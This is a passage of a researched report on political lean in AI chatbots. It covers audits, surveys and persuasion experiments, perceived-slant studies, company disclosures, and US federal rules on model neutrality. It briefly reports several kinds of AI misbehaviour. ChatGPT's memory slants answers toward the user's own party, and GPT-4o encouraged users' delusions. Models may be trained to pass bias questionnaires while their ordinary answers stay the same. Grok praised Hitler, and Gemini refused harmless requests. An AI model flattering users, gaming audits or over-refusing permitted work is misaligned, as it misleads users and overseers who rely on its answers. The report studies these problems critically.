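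None of the nine tests measured political lean, so the size and direction of any political difference between API and product remain unknown. Both studies make it risky to assume that there is no difference. The same caution applies to developers' results when they test a model without its system prompt, because few members of the public use the model that way.

### ChatGPT in users' own accounts

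Just before the American midterm elections, Princeton researchers tested ChatGPT in conditions closer to ordinary use. For the Algorithms+Elections Project's *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026), they recruited 160 ChatGPT users in five states with competitive Senate races. Each participant installed a browser extension that sent political questions to ChatGPT through their own account. It sent each question four times, twice with ChatGPT's memory of earlier conversations on and twice with it off.

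Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.1 rated the answers from −3, favouring the Democrats, to +3, favouring the Republicans. They did not know which answers had drawn on memory. ChatGPT rarely gives the same answer twice, so the researchers had to separate the effect of memory from ordinary variation:

memory effect = average gap between an answer with memory and one without − average gap between two answers in the same setting

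The measured effect of memory was 0.12 standard deviations, or roughly 0.1 points on the seven-point scale. An effect of 0.1 points would mean, for example, that answers in the same setting typically differed by 0.6 points and answers in different settings by 0.7.

That figure includes changes in any direction. The shift towards the participant's own party was 0.10 standard deviations, or about 0.08 points, equivalent to one answer in 12 moving a full point towards the user's side. Some individual changes were much larger. For a Michigan Democrat who cared most about protecting democracy, the answer was rated 0 without memory, but with memory on it recommended the Democratic candidate and was rated −3.

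The judges found only 2 such recommendations in 576 answers to requests for voting advice, both with memory on. The sources and tone of the answers hardly differed between the settings, and the researchers think the slant came mostly from what the answers emphasised. Users would find that hard to notice, because they don't normally see the answers that supporters of the other party receive.

A small shift could still matter if it recurs over many conversations, but the study did not measure whether anyone changed their mind. The researchers call their analysis preliminary and expect some numbers to change. The effect of personalisation could be larger than they found, because ChatGPT often has access to a user's name and approximate location even with memory off. But the two AI judges may make the same mistakes, and participants asked the researchers' questions rather than their own.

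The study's main results also concern the effect of memory, not ChatGPT's overall lean. A developer who tests only fresh accounts, or looks only at the average across users, will not find this kind of slant.

### Why the tests disagree

Some of the conflicts between these tests disappear once their designs are side by side.

| Test | Task | Grader | Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Washington Post | 30-word answers on American policy | A reporter | Models behind the chatbots, personalisation off |
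| Bruinsma and colleagues | Essays, speeches and posts in Swedish | Gemini 2.5 Flash | API |
| Brookings | Two American political quizzes | The quizzes' own scoring | Chat windows, memory off where possible |
| Algorithms+Elections Project | Questions about the midterms | Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.1 | Users' own accounts, memory on and off |

GPT's results differ most between the two tests. Answer length probably explains much of the difference, since a 30-word answer has room for one good argument, while the Swedish texts could run to several hundred words. The replication of the Post's test only partly supports this, because even without the word limit, most of GPT-5.5's answers gave only left-leaning arguments. The issues differed too, and many Swedish proposals, such as a single electricity price zone for the whole country, have no American equivalent. The two teams may also have tested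 different models, since the Post named GPT-5.5 and the Swedish team used whatever OpenAI supplied under the label "chat latest".

Arya's results seem harder to reconcile. It was the most conservative of seven chatbots when Brookings made it choose from fixed answers, but it leaned clearly left when the Post asked it to write. Gab may have changed the model in the months between the tests. Or Gab's training may have taught Arya which answers to choose without changing the arguments it produces. The model that Phan and colleagues retrained showed a similar split between tests. If the second explanation is right, a developer could satisfy an auditor who uses questionnaires without changing the answers most users get.

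The developers' high scores conflict less with the outside tests than they seem to. Anthropic checks whether a model helps both sides equally when the user names a side, and the Swedish data include such requests. The models supported a proposal in 83 to 93 per cent of their texts when the prompt called it a good idea, and opposed it in 97 to 99 per cent when the prompt called it a bad one. Models that follow instructions this readily can score well on Anthropic's paired requests whatever they write by default. OpenAI's test covers default answers, but OpenAI grades them against its own idea of objectivity and does not limit them to 30 words.

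The choice of grader also affects the results. A reporter sorting very short answers into left, right or both has no category for one that is slightly slanted. Gemini 2.5 Flash had five grades available, but it was also judging texts by a closely related Google model. Brookings blames part of the confusion on the lack of a shared standard and wants the industry to adopt one that outsiders can apply. A common test would make scores comparable, but developers could train their models specifically for it.

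### Whether testing changes the models

The Brookings comparison gives little sign that developers respond to outside tests. Rozado's results and others like them had been public for well over a year, but most of the chatbots that answered the same questionnaire had not changed position. The companies may, however, have been working on behaviour that the questionnaire doesn't measure.

Claude changed in a way that looks like a response to criticism. Claude Sonnet 4 regularly answered the quiz questions, adding context about the debate, whereas Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025, refused many of them even when pressed. Brookings suspects that Anthropic had added safeguards but does not link them to an outside audit, and Anthropic had been training Claude for even-handedness since early 2024. More refusals on a quiz are also weak evidence about lean in the answers the model does give. The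 Post later found that 43 per cent of a newer Claude's answers contained only left-leaning arguments.

The clearest case of outside pressure changing a model's politics came from its owner, Elon Musk, rather than from an audit. In July 2025 a user asked Grok to name the biggest threat to Western civilisation, and it answered misinformation and disinformation. Musk called the answer idiotic and said he would "fix in the morning". The next day, a new version answered low birth rates instead. According to Brookings, the New York Times put a set of political questions to Grok's May and July versions and found that more than half the answers had moved to the right. A developer can therefore shift a model's politics within days. However, Musk was not aiming for the centre, and later tests put Grok on the left, on the right or near the middle, depending on the method.

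Results on flattery are more hopeful. Kirgis and colleagues tested ChatGPT's website and found about a third as much harmful behaviour from GPT-5 as from GPT-4o. OpenAI had released GPT-5 after months of press reports about users whose delusions ChatGPT had encouraged, and lawsuits followed. The researchers conclude that company policy can influence such behaviour, but they can't show that the criticism caused the improvement. Public pressure may also do less to reduce political lean, because critics of a political answer may want opposite changes, whereas critics of flattery all want less of it.

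The Post, Swedish, Danish and Princeton results each come from a single round of testing, so none can show whether publishing them affected the chatbots. Repeating the same questions on a new model would not be enough to show this either.

If an auditor asks only 30 new questions in each test, a fall in the left-only share from 80 to 60 per cent could easily be chance, because the margin of error is about 23 points. Repeating the old questions reduces that problem. If the auditor had published only half of them, comparing the results on the published and unpublished questions would help to show whether the developer had trained on the test.

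The auditor would also need to run several rounds before publishing anything, to learn how much the model's answers normally vary. Cen and colleagues recorded unexplained jumps, so a single earlier measurement could easily mislead. The testing itself could follow the method of Wang and colleagues, who used the same type of subscription throughout, opened a fresh browser session for each question, and submitted it to the API and website versions within seconds of each other. A political audit should ideally run the old and new models side by side in the same way, with memory both on and off. Graders from both parties should not know which model wrote which answer, and should record errors and refusals separately.

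Finally, the auditor needs a comparison group, because models from every company may be changing at once. The calculation is

effect of the audit = change in audited models − change in unaudited models

Suppose an audited chatbot's net lean falls from 0.6 to 0.3 after publication, while lean in similar chatbots that the auditor tested but did not name falls from 0.5 to 0.4. The estimated effect of publication is the difference between the two changes, −0.3 − (−0.1), or −0.2. Only a handful of companies make the leading models, and those the auditor did not name can also respond to the published results, which would make the effect look smaller than it is. An auditor could partly address this by randomly choosing which political issues to publish results on for each company. Comparing published with unpublished issues would then detect a response from a company that fixed only the published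 ones, but not from one that improved its answers on every issue. To attribute that broader improvement to the audit, researchers would need the company's own record of what it changed, when and why.

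## Surveys and experiments with users

A lean in a chatbot's answers matters more if many people ask it about politics and the answers change their minds. Surveys and experiments with users can measure both, and can also show whether people notice the lean and whether they notice less of it when a developer tells the model to be neutral.

### How many people ask chatbots about politics

Estimates of the share of Americans who used AI for election information in 2026 range from 8 to 40 per cent. *Few Americans Say They Are Asking AI Chatbots for 2026 Election Information* (Van Green, 2026) reports the lower figure, from a mid-October survey of 5,273 adults by the Pew Research Center, a polling organisation. The higher figure comes from two American non-profits, the National Conference on Citizenship and the Carter Center.

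Much of the gap probably exists because the surveys counted different things. Pew asked only about chatbots and only about the 2026 elections. Verasight's *Views on AI in elections*, a poll of 1,000 adults in March, asked people why they use chatbots for political information, and about 56 per cent said they never do. The remaining 44 per cent or so is close to the higher estimate. The most common reasons were checking a claim and learning about a current issue. People who use chatbots for these purposes may not think of it as looking for election information.

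Polls with questions of intermediate breadth give intermediate results. The pollster Change Research asked registered voters in May which sources they were likely to use to learn about candidates. About 15 per cent planned to seek political information from chatbots, according to caucusai's *Who's Asking AI About the 2026 Election?*. Stanford Impact Labs' *Leveraging AI to Inform American Voters* cites recent surveys in which 10 to 15 per cent of respondents used chatbots to learn about elections.

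People can also read AI-written political information without opening a chatbot. Eddy (2026) reports in *Americans Increasingly Say They See AI Summaries in Search Results* that about 77 per cent of American adults see these summaries at least sometimes. Someone who searches for a candidate's name and reads the summary might answer yes to a survey question about getting political information from AI, but no to one about getting it from chatbots.

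*The Share of Americans Who Get News From AI Chatbots* (Haner, 2026) found that 15 per cent of adults got news from chatbots at least sometimes in August 2026, up from 9 per cent in 2025. Another 20 per cent did so rarely and 65 per cent never did. The 35 per cent who ever got news this way is lower than the "nearly half" in the Washington Post's report. Only 1 per cent preferred chatbots to other ways of getting news, and 57 per cent of those who ever used them for news said they came across inaccurate information at least sometimes.

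| Survey | What it counted | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Pew, October 2026 | Adults using chatbots for information about the 2026 elections | 8% |
| Change Research, May 2026 | Registered voters planning to seek political information from chatbots | 15% |
| Pew, August 2026 | Adults who get news from chatbots at least sometimes | 15% |
| Pew, August 2026 | Adults who ever get news from chatbots | 35% |
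| Verasight, March 2026 | Adults who ever use chatbots to inform themselves about politics | About 44% |

In Pew's October survey, 40 per cent of people who used chatbots for election information wanted suggestions about how to choose whom to vote for, according to *Pew finds 8% of U.S. adults use AI chatbots for election information* (2026), a local news report. This figure is easy to confuse with the higher estimate, but it is a share of the 8 per cent of adults who used chatbots for election information, or about 3 per cent of all adults. Among the same users, 76 per cent looked for candidates' positions. Both percentages are based on 427 respondents and have a margin of error of 5.7 points.

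Records of conversations don't depend on how people interpret a survey question. Jonathan Nagler of New York University found that between 5 and 18 per cent of queries were political in two collections, one from Grok and one of donated ChatGPT conversations. *What We Now Know About AI and Elections* (Bode and Groome, 2026) reports that users asked for facts, such as the date of an election, much more often than for judgments.

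Some people do rely on a chatbot for much more. NPR's *People are asking ChatGPT to help them decide how to vote* (2026) describes a West Virginia voter who spent hours going through the ballot with ChatGPT. Other voters used chatbots for minor races that the press hardly covered. Such users are few, but a slanted answer could have more influence on them than on someone who already knows the candidates.

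### Whether a slanted chatbot changes people's views

*Hidden Persuaders* (2024), by Potter, Lai and colleagues, comes closest to testing the effect of an ordinary default lean. The researchers first had 18 models vote in a simulated American presidential election, and the models favoured the Democratic nominee. Then 935 registered voters discussed the election with Claude 3, Llama 3 or GPT-4 over five exchanges. The researchers didn't tell the models to persuade anyone, but the Democratic nominee's lead among the participants grew from 0.7 to 4.6 percentage points.

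That 3.9-point change is large for a presidential election, in which most campaign contacts have very small effects, but it involves few people. In a group of 935, it could come from about 18 voters switching from one candidate to the other, or about 36 moving between a candidate and no preference. The figures compare the same people before and after a conversation, so they don't show whether the models' lean caused the change. Some voters might have shifted after any discussion of the candidates' policies. Potter and colleagues say more research is needed to learn which aspects of the conversations changed people's choices.

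*Biased LLMs Can Influence Political Decision-Making* (2025), by Fisher, Feng and colleagues, isolates the effect of lean better because it includes a neutral model for comparison. The researchers recruited 150 Republicans and 149 Democrats and randomly gave each a liberal, conservative or neutral version of ChatGPT. In one task, participants gave their opinions on obscure subjects, such as covenant marriage, before and after talking to the model. In the other, they acted as a mayor dividing spare money among education, welfare, public safety and veterans' services, and could revise the budget after discussing it with the model.

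Participants who used a partisan model were significantly more likely to move towards its side in both tasks, even when they belonged to the other party. The models often swayed people by changing the subject. The conservative one steered conversations about the budget away from schools and welfare towards safety and veterans. But hidden instructions told the models to respond as, for example, a "radical right U.S. Republican", so their slant was far stronger than any found in a mainstream chatbot. The tasks also covered topics on which few people have firm views.

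In the third experiment, Lin, Czarnek and colleagues randomly assigned people to talk to a model that openly argued for one of the two leading candidates in a national election (*Persuading Voters Using Human–Artificial Intelligence Dialogues*, *Nature*, 2025). They measured support for the candidates on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Election | Participants | Average shift among the opposing candidate's supporters |
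|---|---|---|
| United States, 2024 | 2,306 | 3.9 points towards Harris, 1.5 points towards Trump |
| Canada, 2025 | 1,530 | About 10 points |
| Poland, 2025 | 2,118 | About 10 points |

The larger American effect was roughly four times that of political advertisements tested in earlier presidential elections. Its match with the 3.9 points in *Hidden Persuaders* is a coincidence. Lin and colleagues measured how strongly people supported a candidate, whereas Potter and colleagues measured a lead in votes. Many people can move 3.9 points on a 100-point scale of support without changing their vote.

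Potter's and Fisher's teams measured the effects soon after the conversations. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational Artificial Intelligence* (2025), by Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, provides better evidence on how long persuasion lasts. It reports experiments with nearly 77,000 people in Britain, using models instructed to persuade. When the researchers contacted some participants again a month later, between 36 and 42 per cent of the original effect remained.

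A model with a mild default lean would probably influence users less per conversation than one that campaigns, but it could still do harm. Lin and colleagues found that the models persuaded mainly with facts and evidence rather than sophisticated psychological techniques. An answer that lists four good arguments for one side and none for the other provides the same kind of material, even if nobody intended it to persuade. A default lean also pushes all of a chatbot's users in one direction, while campaign bots for rival candidates could partly cancel each other out.

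The effect on a whole electorate depends on how many people have such conversations:

change in the national lead = share of voters affected × change in the lead among them

If 8 per cent of voters had a conversation that produced the 3.9-point effect Potter and colleagues measured, the national lead would change by about 0.3 points. If 40 per cent did, it would change by about 1.6 points. Even the smaller change could decide a very close race. Both figures are probably too high, though, because most users ask for facts and part of the effect fades before election day.

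Real users also choose their own questions, which the experiments only partly reproduce. Rafael Batista, a researcher at Johns Hopkins University, told NPR that a chatbot might select material that reinforces a voter's existing leaning, so that people "leave more confident, without necessarily learning more about the world". Princeton's audit of ChatGPT's memory found a small slant of that kind.

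### The study of perceived slant

Sean Westwood of Dartmouth and Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall of Stanford ran the largest study of whether readers notice a lean. They put questions on 30 political topics, such as school vouchers and birthright citizenship, to 24 models from eight companies, and showed the answers to 10,007 Americans without naming the models. Participants compared answers head to head and judged their slant, making 180,126 assessments, or 18 each.

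Hall told Harrison that political quizzes don't resemble the way people use chatbots, so their scores are hard to interpret. The researchers therefore used open questions, including some suggested by participants. Hiding the models' names also matters, because a reader who knows an answer came from Elon Musk's xAI might judge the company instead of the text.

Participants saw nearly all the models' answers as left-leaning on 18 of the 30 questions, and they saw one widely used model's answers that way on 24. They perceived the strongest slant in OpenAI's models, followed by xAI's, and the weakest in Google's. On average, the perceived slant of models from Google and DeepSeek was statistically indistinguishable from neutral.

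Harrison reports that the perceived slant of OpenAI's models was four times that of Google's. The ranking is more informative than the ratio, because the ratio could be ten if Google's true score were slightly closer to zero, and readers would hardly notice that change in slant.

Republicans saw a left slant in the models of all eight companies and Democrats saw one in the models of seven, though Republicans thought it was stronger. The Democrats' judgments are better evidence of a left slant, because if people only called answers biased when they disagreed with them, Democrats should have seen left-leaning answers as neutral and neutral ones as leaning right.

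Republicans and Democrats agree on the direction of the slant, but Republicans may see a large lean where Democrats see a slight one, and the ratings can't show which group is right. The company rankings are also dated. In the Post's test, which reused the study's questions a year later, DeepSeek's newer model leaned strongly left.

### What happened when models were told to be neutral

The researchers also gave models a short instruction to take a neutral stance and had participants rate the new answers. Few studies have directly tested such a simple remedy on human readers. Because the same models answered with and without the instruction, the researchers could attribute the difference to it.

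Perceived slant fell by a statistically significant amount, and Polarization Research Lab reports that the effect was clearest among Republicans. This doesn't show that the fall was large or that readers now saw every model as neutral.

Participants also rated the neutral answers higher in quality and trusted them more. Republican participants were modestly more likely to consider using the model that wrote them. That is still useful to companies, which may worry that balanced answers would bore or annoy customers. But stated interest is weaker evidence than behaviour, and the study didn't track which chatbot people went on to use.

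These results seem to conflict with PRISM, in which people gave lower ratings to answers that disclaimed any opinion. The results probably differ because the two studies tested different kinds of neutrality. An answer that disclaims any opinion gives the reader little, whereas the neutral answers in this study could present strong arguments on both sides.

The instruction also led the models to use more words such as "balance", "careful" and "complex", and to express more ambivalence. Readers may have been responding partly to this cautious tone. A model could write "this is a complex issue with many sides" and still give three arguments for one side and one for the other. Researchers could separate the effects of tone and content by showing people balanced and one-sided arguments, each written in both a cautious and a plain tone.

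The researchers also did not test whether the instruction made answers less accurate or less helpful on other tasks. This is worth checking because Phan and colleagues found that even-handedness instructions made Claude less helpful. The questions in the perceived-slant study mostly involved trade-offs between values, so its results provide little evidence about how a neutral instruction affects answers to questions of fact.

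### Perceived slant as a target

Hall suggests that companies could measure how slanted users perceive their models to be and adjust the models so that more people trust them. Perceived slant has an advantage as a target because it doesn't depend on a developer's definition of bias or on a model grading its own answers. If Democrats and Republicans both see a left slant in an answer about school vouchers, a company would find it hard to dismiss this as a partisan complaint.

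Readers can mistake accuracy for slant. Hall acknowledges this danger and says that matters of fact or principle may sometimes need to outweigh users' perceptions. Westwood, Grimmer and Hall don't think it explains their results, because facts alone can't resolve most of the disputes they chose. But a company that adopted the measure would probably apply it to a much wider range of questions.

In an invented example of how the target could go wrong, readers rate two answers about the cause of recent global warming, using negative numbers for a left slant and positive numbers for a right slant.

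| Answer | Democrats' average | Republicans' average | Half Democrats, half Republicans | Three-quarters Democrats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human activity is the main cause | 0 | −1.2 | −0.6 | −0.3 |
| Scientists have no idea of the cause | 0.6 | −0.4 | 0.1 | 0.35 |

With an evenly split panel, the false answer's perceived slant is closer to zero, so training the model to minimise perceived slant would reward the false answer. With the more Democratic panel, the true answer is slightly closer to zero. A developer could reduce the problem by checking accuracy first and using perceived slant only to choose among answers that pass.

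A model can also influence readers who perceive little slant in it. A developer who relied on readers' judgments could remove the obvious slant and leave the kind that people find hardest to detect, such as the changes of subject in the budget experiment.

Hall also warns that a neutral stance might reinforce the status quo, which some users would regard as a slant, and that large surveys are too expensive to repeat regularly. Hall suggests surveying small groups of users and training AI models to predict their judgments, but the study found that models were poor at predicting whether people would see another model's answer as biased. This weakness also casts some doubt on developers' tests that rely on AI graders, at least as a guide to what the public will think.

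### Whether warnings protect users

If a developer can't or won't remove a lean, it could warn users about it. A survey by AP-NORC (2026) found that 49 per cent of Americans already had little or no confidence that information from chatbots or AI search results was reliable. But general wariness may not be enough to protect users from a lean. In the experiment by Fisher, Feng and colleagues, people who knew more about AI were somewhat less affected by the partisan models, but the relationship was weak.

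Labelling text as AI-written doesn't seem to make it less persuasive. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025), Gallegos, Shani and colleagues showed 1,601 Americans an AI-written message about a policy, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. Some participants read that an AI had written it, some read that a human expert had, and some saw no label. The messages moved opinions by an average of 9.7 percentage points. Nearly all the participants who saw a label believed it, but the labels made no significant difference to how much the messages persuaded them.

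A more specific warning, about political lean, had more effect. In DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026), *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*, 2,144 Americans each had a three-round conversation with ChatGPT about an economic misconception they held. Some first read a short message indicating that the model was biased against their party. This warning reduced persuasion by 28 per cent compared with a neutral message, and those who received it argued back more.

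Nearly three-quarters of the effect therefore remained despite the warning. ChatGPT was used to correct mistakes in this experiment, so the warning made people more resistant to accurate information, which is a bigger problem for disclosure as a remedy. A warning that a model leans left doesn't identify which answers are slanted, so a conservative who takes it seriously may discount a sound answer about inflation along with a one-sided one about abortion.

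## Disclosure of tuning choices and government rules

A warning about a chatbot's lean leaves each user to correct for it. Disclosing how a company tuned its model may also lead the company to reduce the lean for everyone, because outsiders can see its choices. Some companies publish this information voluntarily. The US government now requires some of it from companies that sell models to federal agencies, and has proposed treating secret ideological tuning as consumer deception.

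### What companies can disclose

| Disclosure | What outsiders learn | What they still don't know |
|---|---|---|
| Model specification | How the company wants the model to handle disputed questions | Whether the model behaves that way |
| System prompt | The standing instructions for one product on one date | The effects of training, web search and filters |
| Data summary | The main sources of text and the filters | How the mix affects the answers |
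| Rating guidelines | Which answers annotators or AI graders should reward | How they apply the guidelines in practice |
| Test results | Measured lean on the company's chosen test | Lean on other tests |

These documents are most useful together. If a specification promises balance on abortion but the system prompt favours one side, a reader can spot the contradiction without measuring anything. Researchers with access to the model can also run it with and without a published prompt to measure the prompt's effect.

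Publication lowers lean only if it leads the developer to change something. Journalists may criticise what they find, customers may switch to another chatbot, someone harmed by the chatbot may use the document in court, or a large buyer may write the promises into a contract. Employees might also write fairer instructions when they expect outsiders to read them, though that effect would be hard to observe.

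### Google's Gemini images

In February 2024, Google's Gemini image generator drew America's Founding Fathers as black women and produced images of racially diverse Nazi soldiers, but refused to make pictures of white people. *AI Transparency* (Burtell and Mahmood, 2026), a paper for the America First Policy Institute, argues that Google's ideological tuning came to light only because the results so clearly contradicted basic history.

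Google apologised and stopped Gemini from generating images of people. It said it had tuned the feature to show a range of people but hadn't allowed for requests where a range was clearly wrong. It said the model had also become too cautious and refused some harmless requests. Google didn't restore the feature until that August, with a newer model.

Public criticism therefore changed a product within weeks, without any disclosure rule. But anyone could see that the pictures were wrong. A chatbot answer that gives three good arguments for a higher minimum wage and none against is not obviously wrong, and most users never see a more balanced answer to compare it with. For this reason, Burtell and Mahmood think disclosure matters more for political answers.

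We can learn little from the episode about lean in text. Google had dealt with an embarrassing fault in its models' images, but their written answers could still favour one side. When Rozado later ranked 20 conversational models, the two that leaned furthest left were versions of Gemini 1.5.

### OpenAI's Model Spec and Anthropic's constitution

OpenAI first published its Model Spec in May 2024 and has revised it several times. It contains general principles and sample requests with good and bad answers, which help show what OpenAI means by objectivity.

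Anthropic's equivalent is a document it calls a constitution, which it also uses in training. The January 2026 version explains the reasons for many of its rules. Anthropic wants people across the political spectrum to regard Claude as fair. By default, Claude should use neutral terms, present balanced information and keep its opinions on divisive political issues to itself.

According to Burtell and Mahmood, most companies don't disclose their tuning choices, and even OpenAI and Anthropic give too little detail for outsiders to judge whether a model behaves as intended. This criticism seems too harsh on Anthropic, since anyone can repeat its bias test, but fairer to OpenAI, whose test outsiders can't fully reproduce.

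A specification can be useful even without a test. In April 2025, critics accused President Trump's team of using ChatGPT to work out its tariffs. The investor Paul Graham suggested to Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, that the company bias its model towards "better policies". Altman replied, "thanks for the feature request; we'll do it". Burtell and Mahmood cite this as evidence that executives deliberately bias their models. Altman's reply may well have been a joke, and they don't identify any subsequent change to ChatGPT. But if OpenAI had acted on the suggestion, critics could have pointed to its written commitment to objectivity.

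### Grok's changing instructions

xAI has published Grok's system prompts since May 2025. The changes that year are the best available case of a developer adjusting a chatbot's politics in public.

| Date in 2025 | What happened |
|---|---|
| February | Users found an instruction to ignore sources saying that Elon Musk or Donald Trump spread misinformation. xAI blamed an employee and removed it. |
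| 14 May | After a change to its prompt, Grok brought up "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations. |
| 15–16 May | xAI called the change unauthorised and began publishing its prompts on GitHub, a site for sharing code. |
| 6 July | xAI told Grok to assume that viewpoints from the media were biased, and not to avoid politically incorrect claims if they were well substantiated. |
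| 8 July | Grok praised Hitler in public posts. xAI deleted the line about politically incorrect claims. |
| 12 July | xAI apologised and blamed the posts on a separate set of old instructions, which had been active for 16 hours. |
| 15 July | xAI said it had changed the prompts again, after Grok 4 had looked up Musk's opinions before giving its own. |

The New York Times tested Grok on 41 political questions written by NORC, a research institute at the University of Chicago. More than half of the answers moved to the right between May and July, particularly on the economy and the role of government. About a third moved to the left, mostly on social issues such as abortion and discrimination. That could mean as few as 21 answers moved right and about 14 moved left, a net shift of about seven answers. xAI also released a new model, Grok 4, on 9 July, so the prompts may not account for the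 whole shift.

Publishing the instructions did not prevent any of this. Reporters noticed the 6 July instructions almost immediately, but xAI removed the line about politically incorrect claims only after Grok's posts had caused a scandal. Publicity restrains a developer that is embarrassed by the change, but Musk had openly promised to change Grok's answers.

Readers also could not be sure that they were seeing everything that mattered. If xAI's explanation of the Hitler posts is right, the text that caused them was not in the main published prompt. Outsiders also have no simple way to confirm that a company is running the prompt it has published.

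Publishing the prompt did make changes to it traceable. GitHub records the date of every revision, so researchers can run one model with each version of the prompt and compare the answers. They can also spot instructions that might distort a test. For example, an instruction xAI published that summer allowed Grok to ignore the format of a political question if the format forced a partisan answer. This could change Grok's score on a forced-choice test without changing what it writes for ordinary users.

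### A proposal for mandatory specifications

On 16 March 2026, the America First Policy Institute proposed that Congress make the largest developers publish what it calls a system specification. As Burtell and Mahmood describe it, the document would cover:

- the model's training objectives, intended values and target behaviour
- the company's policies for different kinds of content
- known limitations and areas of uncertainty
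- changes after pre-training that shape the model's answers and values.

Developers of the most advanced models would also have to publish their test methods and results, including those for truth-seeking and ideological neutrality. Employees who reported violations would get legal protection and might receive a share of any penalty. Until Congress acts, Burtell and Mahmood want the executive branch to encourage the same disclosures through its purchasing.

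Burtell and Mahmood compare a company's political choices to the setting of a dial, and want the public to know where each company has set it. Under their proposal, the government would not decide how a model should lean. They expect disclosure to work through customers and courts.

Customers who learn that a company is steering its model towards a political goal can switch to a competitor. This could produce more balanced chatbots, since in the study of perceived slant, readers trusted neutral answers more. It could also sort users by party. Suppose a left-leaning chatbot has 50 liberal and 50 conservative users, and disclosure prompts 30 of the conservatives to move to a right-leaning rival. The company is left with 50 liberals and 20 conservatives, so it has less reason to move towards the centre. Neither product would lean any less, though someone who wants a range of political chatbots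 might welcome that outcome.

A plaintiff could compare a company's safeguards with those its competitors had disclosed and argue that the company fell below the industry's norm. Burtell and Mahmood's strongest example is from late 2025, when one of Google's models generated false criminal allegations against Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Republican, and set them during an election campaign she never ran. Google soon withdrew the model from the product.

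A false accusation harms an identifiable person, who can sue, but a one-sided answer about taxation usually harms nobody in a way that a court would recognise. Lawsuits could therefore lead companies to make their models more careful about what they write about politicians without changing how the models treat policy. They could also discourage companies from being candid, because plaintiffs can use every specific promise against them.

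The proposal also makes the evidence of lean look slightly more consistent than it is. Burtell and Mahmood cite Rozado's 2024 finding that 23 of 24 models leaned left across 11 political tests, but they don't mention that most models scored as moderates on one of those tests, the Nolan Test.

### Rules for models the government buys

President Trump signed Executive Order 14319, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, on 23 July 2025. It requires federal agencies to buy only language models that comply with two principles.

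**Truth-seeking.** A model should answer factual questions truthfully and prioritize historical accuracy, scientific inquiry and objectivity. It should acknowledge uncertainty when reliable information is incomplete or contradictory.

Under the principle of ideological neutrality, a model should be a nonpartisan tool that does not manipulate answers to favour "ideological dogmas". Developers should not intentionally build in partisan judgments unless the user prompts those judgments or can readily see them.

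The order gives diversity, equity and inclusion as an example of a dogma. Critics can reasonably object that a rule about neutrality should not single out ideas associated with one side. The later guidance to agencies quotes the principle without that example.

The ban on building in partisan judgments covers only intentional ones. If a model leans left because of its training text, its developer may not have broken that part of the rule, although the model might still fail the broader requirement to be neutral. The rule also exempts judgments that users can readily see, so a developer might argue that it can disclose a slanted instruction instead of changing it.

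The two principles may also conflict. Fulay and colleagues found that most of the reward models they trained only to recognise true statements also favoured left-leaning statements. A vendor that improves its model's truthfulness could therefore make neutrality harder to achieve, at least by some measures.

Vought (2025), in *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles*, told agencies how to apply the order. Russell Vought directs the White House's Office of Management and Budget. His memo, M-26-04, sets two levels of disclosure.

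| Level | What an agency requests from the vendor |
|---|---|
| Minimum, for every language model it buys | An acceptable use policy, a summary card for the model, system or data, user guides, and a way to report answers that violate the principles |
| Enhanced, if the agency wants more assurance | Training steps that affect accuracy, system prompts, content filters, attempts to provoke biased answers, changes made to comply with state or foreign regulations, methods and results of bias tests, controls for the buyer, and any changes by a reseller |

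Many vendors could meet the minimum with documents they already have. A summary card may include test scores, but the memo doesn't require a test of political lean at this level. The enhanced level includes bias tests, and Vought gives pairs of prompts on political topics as an example. But an agency can decide not to request these tests, and the memo sets no passing score. It advises agencies against forcing vendors to reveal sensitive details such as model weights, the numbers that store what a model has learned.

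The memo took effect for new contracts on 11 December 2025. Agencies had until 11 March 2026 to update their purchasing policies and give employees a way to report violations. Where practicable, they should also amend existing contracts before extending them. The rules exempt national security systems, though the memo encourages agencies to apply the principles there too. The rules also don't cover free open-source models, but agencies should check those before use.

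Agencies must also tell vendors which requirements are material, meaning important enough to affect eligibility and payment. If a vendor refuses to correct a violation, the agency can then terminate the contract for default. This puts more direct pressure on vendors than a published specification does, because a vendor that ignores the complaint can lose money. The memo expires after two years, on 11 December 2027, unless the budget office's director decides otherwise.

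The controls the memo recommends include additional system instructions that a customer can set. A vendor may therefore be able to satisfy an agency by giving government employees a more neutral version of its chatbot while leaving the public version unchanged.

### The Energy Department's contract clause

The Department of Energy's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2026) implements the memo. The letter is dated 8 May, about two months after the deadline for updating policies. It took effect immediately and contains a clause for contracting officers to add to new contracts.

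The clause is stricter than the executive order in that it covers lean whether or not anyone intended it, including lean that comes from training data. It forbids a system to "systematically favor or disfavor any political party, ideology, or viewpoint" by default, but users can still explicitly request a particular perspective.

Contractors must test for political bias, using paired prompts and ambiguous questions where feasible, and update the tests periodically. They must check again that the system complies at least once a year, unless the government specifies another schedule. The department can request the results, along with the system prompts and safety policies that affect the model's behaviour. Contractors must also give advance written notice of changes likely to affect neutrality.

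If the department finds systematic bias, the contractor has to correct it at no extra cost. A contractor that fails to do so within the time allowed risks a poor performance record, termination or loss of payment for the affected work. Subcontractors have the same obligations.

The clause doesn't specify how large a lean must be to count as systematic, or how many questions a test needs. Small tests can miss large leans. If half of a model's answers take a side, a test of 30 random questions can't reliably distinguish a net lean of 0.2 from zero, while a test of 1,000 could detect a net lean of 0.1. The government approves the tests, so it could require larger ones.

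The department would need to test models with ordinary, neutrally worded questions as well as paired requests like Anthropic's, because the clause concerns default behaviour, which paired requests don't measure.

The letter covers only purchases in which AI is a predominant part of the goods or services, and common office software may be exempt. It also excludes management and operating contracts, under which outside organisations run most of the department's national laboratories. The department plans separate guidance for these contracts because applying the policy to scientific research is complicated.

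### The Federal Trade Commission's proposal

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, announced its *Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) on 1 July. The statement applies an existing ban on deceptive business practices under a theory that would cover chatbots sold to the public. In its announcement, the FTC (2026) reported a 2–0 vote to seek public comments. The comment period closed on 31 July.

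The law firm Steptoe sets out the reasoning in steps:

1. Companies market AI systems as tools for solving problems.
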